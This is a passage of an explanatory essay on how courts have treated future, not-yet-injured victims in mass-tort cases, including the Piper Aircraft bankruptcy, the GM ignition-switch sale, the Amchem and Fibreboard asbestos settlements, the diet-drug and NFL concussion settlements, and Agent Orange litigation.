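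2. The company's liability rests on how it designed, made and sold the product before it filed for bankruptcy.

Epstein's clients failed the first condition because the definition of the group did not require any link to Piper before confirmation. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, an organization of bankruptcy professionals, putting a defective product on the market is not enough if the victim had no involvement with it before confirmation.

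The three tests give different results when applied to the 1993 circumstances of three people who would later be hurt in a plane that Piper had already built and sold.

| Future victim | Accrual test | Conduct test | Piper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who will crash in 1998 | No claim | Claim | Undecided |
| Passenger who will first board a Piper in 1998 | No claim | Claim | No claim |
| Child who will be born in 1996 and fly in 2006 | No claim | Claim | No claim |

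The owner clearly has contact with the product, but the appeals court also mentioned the lack of exposure to a "specific identifiable defective product", and in 1993 nobody could say whether that particular plane was defective. Mark expressly declined to decide whether existing owners had claims. The passenger and the child both fail because neither has had contact with a Piper. Being unborn makes no difference, because a living person who has never been near a Piper is in the same position.

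Epstein and Pilatus complained that this treated identical victims differently. Jones, who crashes just before confirmation, shares in the payments, but Smith, who crashes just after it, gets nothing. Mark answered, "In bankruptcy, as in life, timing matters." Jones can be identified and Smith cannot, but that is a weak reason to deny Smith money, since insurers routinely set money aside for accidents to people they can't yet name. It is a much stronger reason not to cancel his right to sue. Mark thought it might be impossible to give fair notice to everyone who could someday be hurt by a Piper.

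Mark also drew a moral distinction. He wrote that the makers of asbestos and the Dalkon Shield had sold products that science had shown to be harmful, while only a small percentage of Piper's planes would crash, and defects would probably explain only a fraction of those crashes.

### What the victims lost and kept

Without a claim, Epstein's clients had no vote and no right to a share of the sale money. But a discharge cancels only claims, so they kept the right to sue after their injuries. If Piper had stayed in business under the same owners, that right might have been worth more than a share of a bankrupt estate. Piper was selling everything, though, and would have nothing left, so a victim would have to sue the buyer. Mark left the outcome of such suits to state successor liability laws, which vary. Depending on the state where a passenger was killed, the family might have a good case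 against a solvent company or no case at all.

Piper had a reason to provide for people who had no right to demand anything, because some risk to the buyer remained. By AOPA's account, deals kept collapsing over liability until August 1994, when Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act. The act is a statute of repose, like the North Carolina law that defeated CTS's neighbors. With limited exceptions, it bars suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. New bidders appeared immediately. AOPA put the American Piper fleet at 65,000, with all but 9,000 already over the limit, and Piper's president expected only about 1,000 to remain under it within three years. The act had removed most of the liability, and most of Epstein's clients could no longer sue anyone over the original defects.

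### The trust in the final plan

The court confirmed a plan on July 11, 1995, two weeks before the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the future victims had no claims. An investment firm led the $95 million purchase of the business, which became New Piper. *In re Piper Aircraft Corp* (2019), a later decision in the same bankruptcy, explains that Piper's assets would have been worth materially less if the buyer had faced suits over Old Piper's mistakes. The plan therefore created a trust to compensate people hurt in later crashes, again "born or unborn", and a channeling injunction barred them from suing New Piper for Old Piper's wrongdoing.

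The trust received cash, shares, options and debt that New Piper had to repay ahead of its other debts. After seven years, actuaries would recalculate the cost of future claims, and the company would make up any shortfall. About three years after the sale, New Piper wanted to borrow for new models, but the banks insisted on being repaid before the trust, so the company needed the consent of the future victims' lawyer. His financial advisers recommended accepting some cash and letting the banks be repaid first, because a company that could not develop new planes might default on everything it owed the trust.

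This result was better for the victims than the ruling required, but in exchange they lost their right to sue the buyer for Old Piper's faults. It is not obvious how a bankruptcy court can take that right from people who have no claims in the bankruptcy. Courts in the later disputes decided whom the injunction covered by reading the plan's definitions, and they did not have to settle that question.

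Those disputes narrowed the injunction. Lerner's *Piper Aircraft Bankruptcy Court Gives Parties 'Crash' Course* describes lawsuits over two crashes of planes that Old Piper had built. One group of plaintiffs alleged that New Piper had learned of a defect after 1995 and failed to warn anyone. The other alleged that New Piper was too slow to tell pilots to practice stalls at higher altitude. In 2015 the bankruptcy court let both groups proceed outside the trust because their claims concerned New Piper's own conduct, and a district court agreed.

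In 2019 New Piper tried to send the trust a claim over a plane it had built in 2007, arguing that Old Piper had designed it. The court refused, noting that the actuaries had counted only Old Piper's planes when they set the size of the trust. Bilzin Sumberg's *Wrongful Death Lawsuit against Aircraft Company* (2022), a law firm's account of what appears to be the same case, reports that the victim's estate also won on appeal.

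Victims who must go to the trust may be barred by the 18-year limit. According to the law firm Berger Singerman, a magistrate judge recommended in 2017 that the limit should bar insurers' claim over a plane built in 1977 that crashed in 2000. *Piper Aircraft Asks Fla. Court To Modify Claims Trust* (Bolado, 2024) reported that Piper had sued to change the trust's terms, saying the trust held $70 million and paid very little to victims each year while spending millions on lawyers. The trust has the opposite problem to Manville's, probably because the last of Old Piper's planes reached 18 years in about 2013.

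### General Motors and the ignition switch

In the General Motors case, the company itself argued that its customers had claims. GM filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, and within weeks a new company, mostly owned by the U.S. Treasury, bought the business "free and clear" of most of the old company's liabilities. In February 2014 New GM began recalling cars whose ignition could switch off while they were moving, disabling the airbags. It argued that the 2009 sale order barred many of the resulting lawsuits.

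The Second Circuit's opinion, attached to Motors Liquidation Company GUC Trust's *Form 8-K* (2016), rejected much of that argument. People who bought used GM cars after the sale had no connection with Old GM before it, so the order did not bind them. The Piper case used essentially the same reasoning, but here it helped the people without claims, because they could sue a large, solvent carmaker. New GM had to answer for its own conduct after the sale, as New Piper did. It had also agreed to accept liability for accidents after the sale, so future crash victims did not need to win this argument.

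People who already owned the cars in 2009, or had already crashed in them, did have claims that a sale order could cut off. But Old GM knew or should have known about the switch and had not written to tell them that the sale would affect their rights, so the court held that enforcing the order against them would be unfair. Dandeneau's *United States: In GM, Second Circuit Takes a Wrong Turn* (2017) criticizes the court's treatment of unknown claims, pointing out that the judges looked at whether GM knew about the claims rather than whether it knew who the creditors were.

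The bankruptcy judge had heard more than 850 objections to the sale in three days and overruled them, but none of the objectors had been told about the defective switch. This was a problem for New GM because the appeals court could not say with "fair assurance" that the terms would have been the same if the owners had been told about it and had objected.

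## The Amchem and Fibreboard asbestos class settlements

A company can also try to settle with its future victims through a class action, without going bankrupt. In 1993 lawyers brought two such asbestos settlements to federal courts. One covered twenty manufacturers, including Amchem Products, and the other covered Fibreboard, a timber company. Both would have bound people who were still healthy. The Supreme Court struck down the manufacturers' settlement in 1997 and Fibreboard's in 1999.

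### The lawyers and their existing clients

In 1991 a committee of federal judges reported that asbestos cases were taking too long and using up the defendants' money, and it asked Congress for a national compensation scheme. When Congress did not act, a judicial panel sent the asbestos cases awaiting trial in federal courts to one judge in Philadelphia, and the lawyers on each side formed a committee to negotiate.

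According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc., et al. v. Windsor et al* (1997), the plaintiffs' committee rejected an offer in November 1991 that would have settled all present and future cases. Twenty former manufacturers, which handled their claims jointly, then went back to Ronald Motley and Gene Locks, who had led the committee. They represented thousands of people with pending cases, known as their inventory. The companies said they would resist settling the inventory without "some kind of protection for the future". So Motley, Locks and Motley's partner Joseph Rice negotiated terms for people who had not yet sued, none of whom had hired them. Once a deal on future cases looked likely, the companies settled the inventory too, paying more than $200 million in one agreement alone.

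On January 15, 1993, the two sides filed a complaint, an answer and a finished settlement, with no intention of going to trial. The class consisted of everyone who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos at work, or through a family member's work, and had not yet sued, plus their relatives. It included hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions. *Mass Tort Settlement Class Actions*, Tidmarsh's study for the federal courts' research center, describes the nine exposed people who represented the class. Four had mesothelioma, four had no symptoms, and one had a thickened lung lining that caused no symptoms. None had lung cancer or asbestosis, which is lung scarring caused by asbestos.

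Critics suspected that the companies had bought the lawyers' cooperation by paying the lawyers' existing clients well. Smith, dissenting in *Flanagan v. Ahearn*, the later Fibreboard appeal, cited legal scholars who had calculated that Motley got 50 percent more for his own clients than for the class. Stephen Burbank, a court-appointed investigator, compared the inventory settlements with earlier settlements between the same lawyers and companies. He found mostly small differences, and in some cases the inventory clients had done worse than the earlier clients. Both findings can be true, because Burbank's comparison suggests only that the companies did not overpay the inventory clients, and the class may still have received less than the going rate.

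### What the class would have received

The settlement covered mesothelioma, lung cancer, certain other cancers, and conditions such as asbestosis. A person with mesothelioma would get between $20,000 and $200,000. "Extraordinary" mesothelioma claims would get $300,000 on average, but no more than 3 percent of cancer claims could qualify. The settlement also capped the number of claims the companies had to pay each year for each disease, and anyone over the cap would wait until the next year. Opponents pointed out that the average mesothelioma victim in California was recovering $419,674.

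Healthy class members got no money for fear of illness, increased risk or medical check-ups, even in states where they could have sued for these. They could claim if they fell ill, and the companies promised not to dispute liability or argue that the claims were too late. Such a promise would have helped Hans Moor's family, who spent years fighting a Swiss time limit that ran out before his diagnosis.

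The payments did not rise with inflation. Tidmarsh notes that the amounts could rise after ten years, but only by a limited percentage. With no increase and 3 percent annual inflation, $200,000 paid to someone who fell ill in 2023 would buy what about $82,000 bought in 1993.

The class members could leave at two points. The ordinary opt-out period came at the start and ran from November 1, 1993, to January 24, 1994, according to the trial judge's opinion in *Georgine v. Amchem Products, Inc.* (Reed, 1994). The worker who breathed asbestos in 1965 and fell ill in 1995 would have had to decide a year before he had any reason to care. Casimir Balonis was in almost this position. He had worked with asbestos in the late 1940s, and doctors diagnosed his mesothelioma in May 1994, four months after the deadline. He and his wife sued in Maryland anyway and faced contempt proceedings for violating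 the judge's order against separate lawsuits. He died in October 1996.

The settlement also let people opt out once they became ill. This back-end opt-out is the more useful right for an exposed future victim, who by then knows how ill he is and what a jury might award. But only a few people a year could use it, and they had to give up punitive damages. Tidmarsh explains that anyone who was over the year's quota joined a queue for a later year, which is little help to someone with mesothelioma, since most patients die within two years. The companies, however, could withdraw from the settlement after ten years.

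### Why the Supreme Court rejected the Amchem settlement

Reed approved the settlement after hearing 29 witnesses over 18 days. An appeals court overturned his decision in 1996, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to two in an opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

For a class like this one, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires that the questions members share outweigh the questions that differ from person to person. Ginsburg found that they did not, because the members had been exposed to different asbestos products for different lengths of time, had different diseases or none, and lived under different state laws.

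The named plaintiffs must also fairly protect everyone they represent. Ginsburg wrote that people who are already ill want "generous immediate payments", while those who have only been exposed want "an ample, inflation-protected fund for the future". A healthy member would sensibly accept lower payments now in return for inflation protection, a strong right to opt out later and medical criteria that are updated as science advances. A dying member would give up all of these protections for immediate cash. Reed had thought that the plaintiffs shared an interest in generous payments for every disease because each might develop any of them, but this is true only of healthy plaintiffs. One who already has mesothelioma has no reason to care what the fund pays in 2020.

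Reed had also found that the companies could afford to pay everyone under the settlement. Ginsburg answered that the settlement still rationed the money, because it did not adjust payments for inflation and allowed only a small quota of claimants to opt out later. She wanted separate subclasses, each with representatives who understood that they spoke only for that group. The Court did not rule separately on whether the lawyers had a conflict of their own until the Fibreboard case two years later.

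Ginsburg gave two reasons why a judge's finding of fairness was not enough, contrary to what the settlement's supporters argued. Lawyers who can only settle cannot threaten a trial to get a better offer. And the judge sees a bargain that both sides are defending, without the investigation that opponents would normally carry out.

The Court also had doubts about notice, though it did not decide the issue. The organizers had spent millions of dollars on letters, television and print advertisements, and Reed found that more than six million people had received the material. But even a healthy person who knows he was exposed can't judge whether to stay in the class, and nobody can write to a victim's future wife or children. Ginsburg questioned whether adequate notice "could ever be given to legions so unselfconscious and amorphous". People bound by a settlement without knowing it may challenge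 it years later, as some Vietnam veterans did over Agent Orange.

### Fibreboard's limited fund

Fibreboard made asbestos products from the 1920s until 1971. Its most valuable asset was a pair of old insurance policies, one from Pacific Indemnity for 1956–57 and one from Continental Casualty for 1957–59, which had cost about $10,000 a year. Both policies capped payments per person but not in total. In 1990 a California court held that they covered anyone exposed to Fibreboard's asbestos before the policies expired. The insurers appealed, and the appeals court scheduled argument for August 27, 1993. The insurers could owe billions if they lost, but if they won, the policies might be worth nothing and Fibreboard would be bankrupt.

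Both sides therefore had reason to settle before the appeal court ruled. Continental insisted on "total peace", meaning a mandatory class that nobody could leave. If members could opt out, they could wait for the ruling, then sue if the insurers lost or keep the settlement if they won. *In re Asbestos Litigation* (Davis, 1996), the appeals court opinion upholding the deal, describes how talks at the trial judge's home outside Tyler, Texas, ended without agreement. The negotiators then met by chance at a coffee shop in Tyler, where the plaintiffs' lawyers accepted $1.535 billion at around midnight, the night before the appeal was argued.

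The insurers provided $1.525 billion of that and Fibreboard $10 million, all but $500,000 of which came from other insurance. The negotiators expected about 186,000 future claims, or roughly $8,250 for each. A person who fell ill would have to negotiate with a trust, then go through mediation, arbitration and a settlement conference, before they could sue it. In a suit, they could recover at most $500,000, paid over five to ten years.

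As in Amchem, the lawyers also had their own clients. Weeks before the class deal, Fibreboard and Continental agreed to settle about 45,000 pending claims, nearly all from Motley's firm, for more than the usual amount. Half the money was due at closing, and the rest depended on either the class settlement succeeding or the insurance dispute ending favorably.

Rule 23 allows a class action without opt-outs when many people have claims on a fund that is too small to pay them all. In a 1909 New York case, a steamship ticket seller had fled with the money of more than 150 customers, leaving only a $15,000 bond. The court let one customer sue for everyone, so that the first to collect would not take it all. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), Justice David Souter wrote for a seven-to-two majority that such cases had three things in common: the fund had a definite limit too low to cover the claims,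 all of it went to the claimants, and everyone with a similar claim shared fairly.

Fibreboard's fund had a limit mainly because the negotiators had agreed on one. The lower courts took the value of the insurance from a backup agreement between Fibreboard and its insurers, without independently determining what the insurers might have to pay. Souter did not accept the agreed figure as a maximum because the lawyers' existing clients stood to gain from almost any settlement that a judge would approve.

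The fund also left out many people with similar claims. The class excluded the 45,000 inventory clients and the plaintiffs in other pending cases, who together may have been as many as a third of the expected claimants, and the inventory clients had better terms. Within the class, present and future victims needed separate lawyers. So did people exposed before 1959, when Continental's policy ended, because their claims were worth more than those of people exposed afterward. Souter rejected the lower courts' view that the settlement avoided these conflicts by treating everyone alike, because treating different people alike is itself a choice about who gets the money.

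Fibreboard also kept almost everything it owned. The trial judge valued the company at $235 million apart from its asbestos liabilities, so its own contribution of $500,000 was about 0.2 percent of its worth. In 1997 a buyer paid about $515 million for it and took on $85 million of debt. Souter found it hard to reconcile this with the claim that necessity justified denying class members the right to opt out, though the Court did not decide whether this problem alone would have invalidated the settlement. He also did not think the capped right to sue made up for the lack of an opt-out, since Fibreboard had settled about a dozen cases for more than $500,000 each.

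### What the guardian's endorsement was worth

In October 1993 the trial judge in Fibreboard, Robert Parker, appointed Eric Green, a law professor at Boston University, as guardian ad litem for the class, a person who protects the interests of people who cannot act for themselves in a case. Parker wanted someone who knew asbestos litigation but did not represent asbestos claimants. Green was to report on whether the settlement was fair to the class members, and he endorsed it.

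By then the two sides had agreed on the price. They kept negotiating hundreds of details until December 23, but Green's assignment was to review and report. He could not ask the insurers for more money, threaten to sue them or withhold a consent they needed. Leon Silverman had more power in the Manville bankruptcy, where he could help draft the plan and ask for a trustee to take over the company.

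Green's endorsement therefore addresses only whether the class was better off with this settlement than without it. He may well have been right that it was, but that isn't evidence that nobody could have got the class a better deal, which was the question that mattered to Souter. Green was also speaking for everyone in the class, and a guardian in that position can approve a fair total without taking a side on how the sick and the healthy should divide it. Tidmarsh points out that none of the five mass settlements he studied had a structure designed specifically to protect future claimants, and he doesn't count Green's appointment as one.

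A reviewer can do more if the parties need his approval. One of Tidmarsh's other cases concerned an artificial heart valve that sometimes broke and killed the patient. The judge, Arthur Spiegel, held hearings and wrote down his concerns about the settlement before ruling on it. Pfizer and the class lawyers then agreed on better terms, including money for patients' spouses.

### The case for accepting the settlements

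Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in both cases, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens. He argued that the majority was comparing the settlements with a day in court that most victims would never get. The judges' committee had found that 61 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation went to lawyers and other costs, and that the cases took almost twice as long as other lawsuits. In one Texas class action, 448 of the 3,000 members died while the case was pending. Parker had calculated that closing 30 of those cases a month would take six and a half years, and that more than 5,000 new ones would be filed in that time.

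In Amchem, Breyer thought future victims had gained more than Ginsburg acknowledged. They no longer had to file early to beat a deadline, and someone who had been paid for a mild condition could claim again for cancer. He also suggested an inflation adjustment might not be worth much if most of the class was old. That argument is weak for the people Ginsburg worried about, because their illnesses may be decades away. His warning about subclasses is stronger, since each added group of lawyers makes a deal harder to reach. He wanted to send the case back to the appeals court, which had given the settlement no weight in the class's favor.

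The Fibreboard case suits his argument better because the insurance money might have disappeared within weeks. Parker had found that no qualified lawyers without conflicts were available in time. He had also found that the high price for the inventory cases helped the class, because the lawyers could say they would not take less for future victims than for their own clients.

A rough calculation also supports Breyer. If the $1.535 billion and Fibreboard's entire $235 million had gone through ordinary litigation, and 39 cents of each dollar had reached victims, they would have received about $690 million. Parker expected the trust to spend 15 percent on costs, which would have left about $1.3 billion. Claimants would have kept about $980 million of that even if they had all paid lawyers the maximum 25 percent fee.

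The calculation assumes that the insurers would not have paid more to lawyers who worked only for the class. Breyer thought arguing over the exact value of the fund was like arguing over whether there was $15,000 or $20,000 to pay $30,000 in claims. Souter replied that this difference was crucial to people who had no right to leave the class. Smith, in the appeals court, doubted the class had gained much at all, since Fibreboard and its insurers had strong reasons to settle their own dispute. They settled it for $2 billion in the backup agreement, which survived the Supreme Court's ruling, so rejecting the class settlement did not leave victims without the insurance money. But the backup agreement existed partly because the class lawyers had insisted on it.

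Chief Justice William Rehnquist voted with the majority in the Fibreboard case but said he would agree with Breyer if he were designing a system from scratch. Both he and Ginsburg thought the solution had to come from Congress, which never passed one. The companies' later history lends some support to Breyer's warning. Armstrong and U.S. Gypsum, two of the twenty companies in the Amchem settlement, were bankrupt by mid-2001. Fibreboard and Owens Corning, which had bought it, went bankrupt in 2000. It is uncertain whether the settlements would have prevented these bankruptcies, because the companies also faced suits from people outside the classes.

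*An Experiment in Law Reform*, a law review article, finds that asbestos litigation after the ruling came to resemble the settlement. Most states with heavy asbestos caseloads now make people without impairment wait until they are ill to pursue their claims, which saves money for the sick. But the states did this through statutes and court decisions, which do not release companies from all future claims in return. Lawyers still have to satisfy both rulings when they settle on behalf of future victims, as they tried to do over the weedkiller Roundup in 2026.

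### Letting people leave after they fall ill

If nobody can properly represent a healthy person, one answer is to let that person decide later. The heart-valve settlement did this almost without restriction. A patient whose valve broke, or the family if the patient died, could take a payment set by a formula, go to arbitration or sue for full damages. The settlement did not limit how many people could sue, and Pfizer kept nearly all its legal defenses. Tidmarsh considers this choice the settlement's main strength, because patients made it when they knew their condition. It was easier to arrange than in the asbestos cases because nobody in the class had yet suffered a broken valve, so no injured members were competing for the money.

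The largest test of the idea involved diet drugs. In 1997, after doctors linked two of its drugs to leaking heart valves, American Home Products (later Wyeth) withdrew them. About six million Americans had taken the drugs. Two years later the company agreed to pay up to $3.75 billion in a class settlement. Powell's *Class Settlement of Mass Tort Cases* (2006) counts both this litigation and the Fibreboard case among the notable developments after Amchem.

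The class had subclasses with their own lawyers. Members could opt out at the start, after a heart scan showed a leaking valve, or through a back-end opt-out if the leak later became serious. People who left at the later stages could not seek punitive damages, but the company agreed not to argue that they had sued too late. The settlement did not cover a rare and often fatal lung disease linked to the drugs, so people who developed it kept their full right to sue.

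The early exits cost the company a great deal. Tens of thousands of people left after their scans and sued. Law firms organized mass screenings, and the settlement trust received so many doubtful scans that in 2002 the judge ordered an audit of every claim for serious valve damage. The company later added more than $1 billion for the milder claims, and it eventually set aside about $21 billion for all its diet-drug liabilities. Some of that money went to people with little or no injury, so the total overstates how much the exits helped real victims. Defendants that want to know their final bill resist such exits because of costs like these.

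| Settlement | Right to sue after falling ill | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amchem (rejected) | A few people each year | No punitive damages |
| Fibreboard (rejected) | Yes, after mediation and arbitration | $500,000 cap; suit against the trust only |
| Heart valves | Yes | Company keeps most defenses |
| Diet drugs | Yes, if an early scan found a leak | No punitive damages |
| Football | No | Not applicable |

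### The football settlement

The National Football League's settlement with its retired players offered better representation and more secure money instead of a chance to leave the settlement later. The class included more than 20,000 former players, many of whom had sued the league for hiding the dangers of concussions. It was split into two subclasses, each with its own lawyer, one for players already diagnosed with a listed brain disease and one for those who were not.

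The first version, in 2013, had a fixed budget of $765 million, including $675 million for awards. Judge Anita Brody refused even preliminary approval because she feared the money would run out. The league then agreed to remove the cap on awards. The separate lawyer for undiagnosed players had supported the capped version, so on this point the judge's power to reject the settlement helped future victims.

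Under the final terms, players can file claims for 65 years, and awards can rise with inflation by up to 2.5 percent a year. The maximum award is $5 million for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and $3.5 million for Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. Players also got a baseline medical examination so that doctors could later measure any decline. Removing the cap mattered because total awards had passed $1 billion by early 2024.

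Separate counsel did not prevent all unfairness. The usual method of scoring dementia tests compared Black players with other Black people, whose average scores were lower, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player to qualify. Two former players sued over this in 2020, and the parties later agreed to remove race from the scoring.

The largest gap in coverage is chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head that doctors can diagnose with certainty only after death. The settlement paid up to $4 million for players who had died with CTE before Brody approved the deal on April 22, 2015, but nothing for CTE in players who died later. Its defenders said that a payment available only after death might encourage suicide, and that many players with CTE would qualify through dementia. The appeals court accepted the exclusion in 2016, noting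 how little scientists knew about the disease. The two sides must discuss new diagnostic methods at least every ten years, but the league can refuse any change.

Depression and aggression, which researchers have associated with CTE, do not qualify for an award either. If a former player who stayed in the class dies today with CTE but without any of the listed diseases, his family receives no award and cannot sue the league.

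## The Agent Orange settlement: a fund that closed before some veterans fell ill

A future victim who gets nothing from a settlement can still sue and argue that the settlement never bound him. Lawyers call this a collateral attack, because it challenges an old judgment through a new lawsuit instead of an appeal. Two Vietnam veterans tried this in the late 1990s. They had fallen ill after the fund that a 1984 settlement created to compensate Agent Orange victims stopped paying. They won the right to sue but later lost their cases.

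American forces sprayed Agent Orange and similar herbicides over Vietnam to strip away the jungle that hid enemy troops. One of Agent Orange's two ingredients contained traces of dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing. Veterans blamed the dioxin for cancers, skin disease and birth defects in their children, and in the late 1970s they began suing the manufacturers.

### How healthy veterans came to be in the class

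In 1983 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York who later supervised the Manville trust, certified a class action. The class covered members of the American, Australian and New Zealand forces who "were injured" by exposure in or near Vietnam between 1961 and 1972, along with their spouses, parents and children born before 1984. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Agent Orange Settlement Fund* puts the class at about 10 million people.

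The deadline to opt out was May 1, 1984. The trial was due to start on May 7. According to Public Citizen, Weinstein called the lawyers in for a weekend of talks that ended in a deal at three o'clock that morning. Seven companies, including Dow and Monsanto, agreed to pay $180 million. The agreement stated that the class included people "who have not yet manifested injury". The opt-out period had ended six days earlier, and Weinstein did not open a new one.

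Public Citizen blames the companies, which demanded a release from all future claims. But the veterans' own lawyers had earlier asked to include healthy veterans, over the companies' objections. Both accounts make sense, since companies want fewer plaintiffs when they face trial but want to bind as many people as possible when they settle.

In 1993 an appeals court held that the original notice had covered healthy veterans, because a person is injured when a harmful substance enters his body. Four years later the Supreme Court refused Michael Buckley compensation for his fear of cancer because he had no symptoms. The cases involved different laws, but under the two rulings exposure alone could end a person's right to sue without entitling him to compensation.

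### Dividing the money

The companies paid a lump sum and left the court to divide it. Weinstein (1985), in *In Re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation*, found no substantial evidence linking Agent Orange to any disease except chloracne, a severe skin condition. He therefore saw no basis for paying people according to their illness, and dividing the money equally would have given each person too little to matter.

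He adopted most of a plan by Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer he had appointed to advise him. The plan worked like an insurance policy. About $150 million would go to exposed veterans who were totally disabled, and to the families of those who had died, unless an accident or other physical trauma was the main cause. Claimants did not have to prove that Agent Orange was responsible. Another $45 million would pay for services to veterans and their families.

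Weinstein estimated that a disabled veteran would receive $731 for each year of total disability from 1985 through 1994, and half that for each earlier year back to 1970. Veterans received no credit for years after they turned 60.

| First full year of total disability | Estimated total award |
|---|---|
| 1970 | $12,792.50 |
| 1980 | $9,137.50 |
| 1985 | $7,310 |
| 1990 | $3,655 |
| 1995 | $0 |

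The last row follows from Weinstein's decision to pay nothing for deaths or disabilities after December 31, 1994. He reasoned that the longer after the war an illness appeared, the more likely it was to have another cause. According to Dow Chemical's *Supplemental Brief of Defendants-Appellees*, he also thought that keeping the fund open indefinitely would leave too little for the veterans who most needed help. When veterans who had fallen ill after the settlement sued in 1989 and 1990, he dismissed their cases, partly because he expected almost all valid claims to appear before the end of 1994.

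The fund helped some future victims. About 52,000 of the 105,000 applicants received an average of $3,800 each. Of the $196.5 million in cash payments, about $52 million went to people who died or became disabled after the settlement date. The rest of the fund went mostly to 83 organizations that helped veterans. The court closed the fund in September 1997.

### Two diagnoses after the deadline

Joe Isaacson served in Vietnam in 1968 and 1969 as an Air Force crew chief, at a base used by the planes that sprayed the herbicides. Doctors diagnosed his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in 1996. Daniel Stephenson served from 1965 to 1970, partly as a helicopter pilot, and learned in February 1998 that he had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

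Isaacson sued in a New Jersey state court in 1998, and the companies moved the case to federal court. Stephenson sued in a federal court in Louisiana in 1999, at first without a lawyer. Both cases went to Weinstein, who dismissed them because the 1984 settlement had already resolved their claims.

The Second Circuit disagreed in *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co.* (2001). A judgment in a class action binds absent members only if somebody adequately represented them. The settlement had ended all future claims but paid only for harm that appeared by 1994, so the interests of Isaacson and Stephenson conflicted with those of the veterans who had represented them. The court relied on *Amchem* and *Fibreboard*, which had required separate representation for present and future victims. It concluded that the two men had never been proper parties to the settlement and could sue.

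The companies objected that courts had already decided this question. The Second Circuit had upheld the settlement in 1987, and in 1993 it had rejected suits by veterans who fell ill after 1984. In 2001 the court answered that the veterans in the 1993 case could still claim from the fund, and that no court had specifically considered people who fell ill after the money was gone. Dow's brief gives reason to doubt the second point, because it quotes objectors in the first appeal who had complained about exactly those people.

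### The tie in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court took the case and, on June 9, 2003, treated the two men differently in *Dow Chemical Co. et al. v. Stephenson et al* (2003). The justices set aside the ruling in Isaacson's favor and told the appeals court to reconsider it for a reason unrelated to representation: a recent decision had rejected the legal ground on which the companies had moved his case out of state court.

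Stephenson had chosen federal court, so his case did raise the question of representation. The justices split four to four. Justice Stevens took no part and gave no reason, though Legal Newsline's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear Agent Orange lawsuits* reports that his son, a Vietnam veteran, had died of cancer in 1996. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place but sets no national precedent. Stephenson could therefore continue his suit, but the Supreme Court had not decided whether other future victims could do the same.

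### How the companies won

Within a week of the cases returning to Weinstein after the 2001 ruling, the companies asked him to dismiss Isaacson's and Stephenson's claims under the government contractor defense. Fourteen other sets of plaintiffs who had discovered their illnesses after 1994 eventually joined Isaacson and Stephenson. Weinstein ruled for the companies in 2004. The Second Circuit (2008) upheld the dismissals in all sixteen cases and held that the companies had been entitled to move cases like Isaacson's to federal court.

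The defense protects companies that supply the government with what it ordered. People generally cannot sue the federal government over its policy choices, such as which weapons to buy. If they could sue the manufacturer over the same choices, the courts would be second-guessing the government indirectly. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court set three conditions for the defense:

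1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The product met them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The first condition was the hardest for the companies to meet. Their contracts did not mention dioxin, and a German firm had a slower, lower-temperature process that produced much less of it. The court accepted that the companies might have been able to fill their orders using this process. But the Army had examined the toxicity data in 1963, found "no health hazard" to the troops, and kept ordering. The court treated those further orders as approval of the product, including the dioxin in it.

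The companies easily met the second condition, because the veterans' own expert agreed that herbicide containing dioxin could meet the specifications. On the third, the court doubted that the companies could prove they had told the government everything, but it required them to disclose only dangers serious enough to influence the military's decision. The companies knew mainly of chloracne and liver damage in factory workers, and the government already knew that the herbicide could harm the skin.

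This reading of the third condition disadvantages people with latent injuries. The veterans had cancer, which nobody had identified as a danger of the herbicide when the companies made it, so the companies had nothing to warn about. The longer a disease takes to appear, the less likely the supplier is to have known of it when selling the product.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the veterans' appeals on March 2, 2009 (Lipman, *Agent Orange Crusade Ends In High Court Refusal*, 2009). The defense has since narrowed. In April 2026 the Court let a soldier sue a contractor whose employee had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. According to *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the defense now applies only where the government directed the contractor to do the very thing the suit is about. Nobody directed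 the companies to use the dirtier process, so the 2008 court's reasoning might be harder to justify today, although the Army knowingly kept buying the product.

### Should courts reopen old settlements?

The veterans argued that nobody had represented their interests. FindLaw's *United States Supreme Court Hears Challenge* (2003) reports that all the veterans who represented the class were already ill. Weinstein had also refused to appoint separate lawyers for members who objected to the terms. He held public hearings around the country, and some healthy veterans objected, but they could not block the deal. According to Public Citizen, Isaacson and Stephenson knew nothing about it.

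But a separate lawyer might not have won them much from the fund. If another 52,000 people had shared the same cash, the average payment would have fallen to about $1,900. A veteran who became totally disabled at the start of 1994 could expect about $731, so Isaacson and Stephenson did not lose much by missing the deadline. They lost the right to sue as well, but it turned out to be worth nothing. Weinstein had also dismissed the cases of 281 veterans who opted out in 1984, partly because they could not prove that Agent Orange had made them ill.

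The companies argued that they had paid to end the litigation. A company will pay less for a settlement that might be reopened. Suppose it would pay $180 million to end all claims for good but sees a one in five chance that future victims will reopen the case and cost it another $200 million. It should then offer $40 million less, and the people who are already ill will bear most of that loss. John Beisner, a lawyer for a manufacturers' group, warned in The Christian Science Monitor's *Agent Orange back in court* (2003) that the case could threaten the finality of every class settlement.

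The reopened Agent Orange cases cost the companies legal fees but no damages. The settlement itself had also cost them little. The Second Circuit called the $180 million "nuisance value", at most a small multiple of what the companies would have paid their lawyers to keep fighting. Reopened cases would be a much greater risk for a company without such a strong defense, as the cost of the later exits from the diet-drug settlement suggests.

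The companies' better point is that they did not choose the cutoff. Weinstein set it a year after they agreed to pay, without their involvement. But they could have insisted that the money last as long as the release they bought. Other defendants can protect themselves this way, and the NFL came closer to doing so when it agreed to uncapped awards for 65 years.

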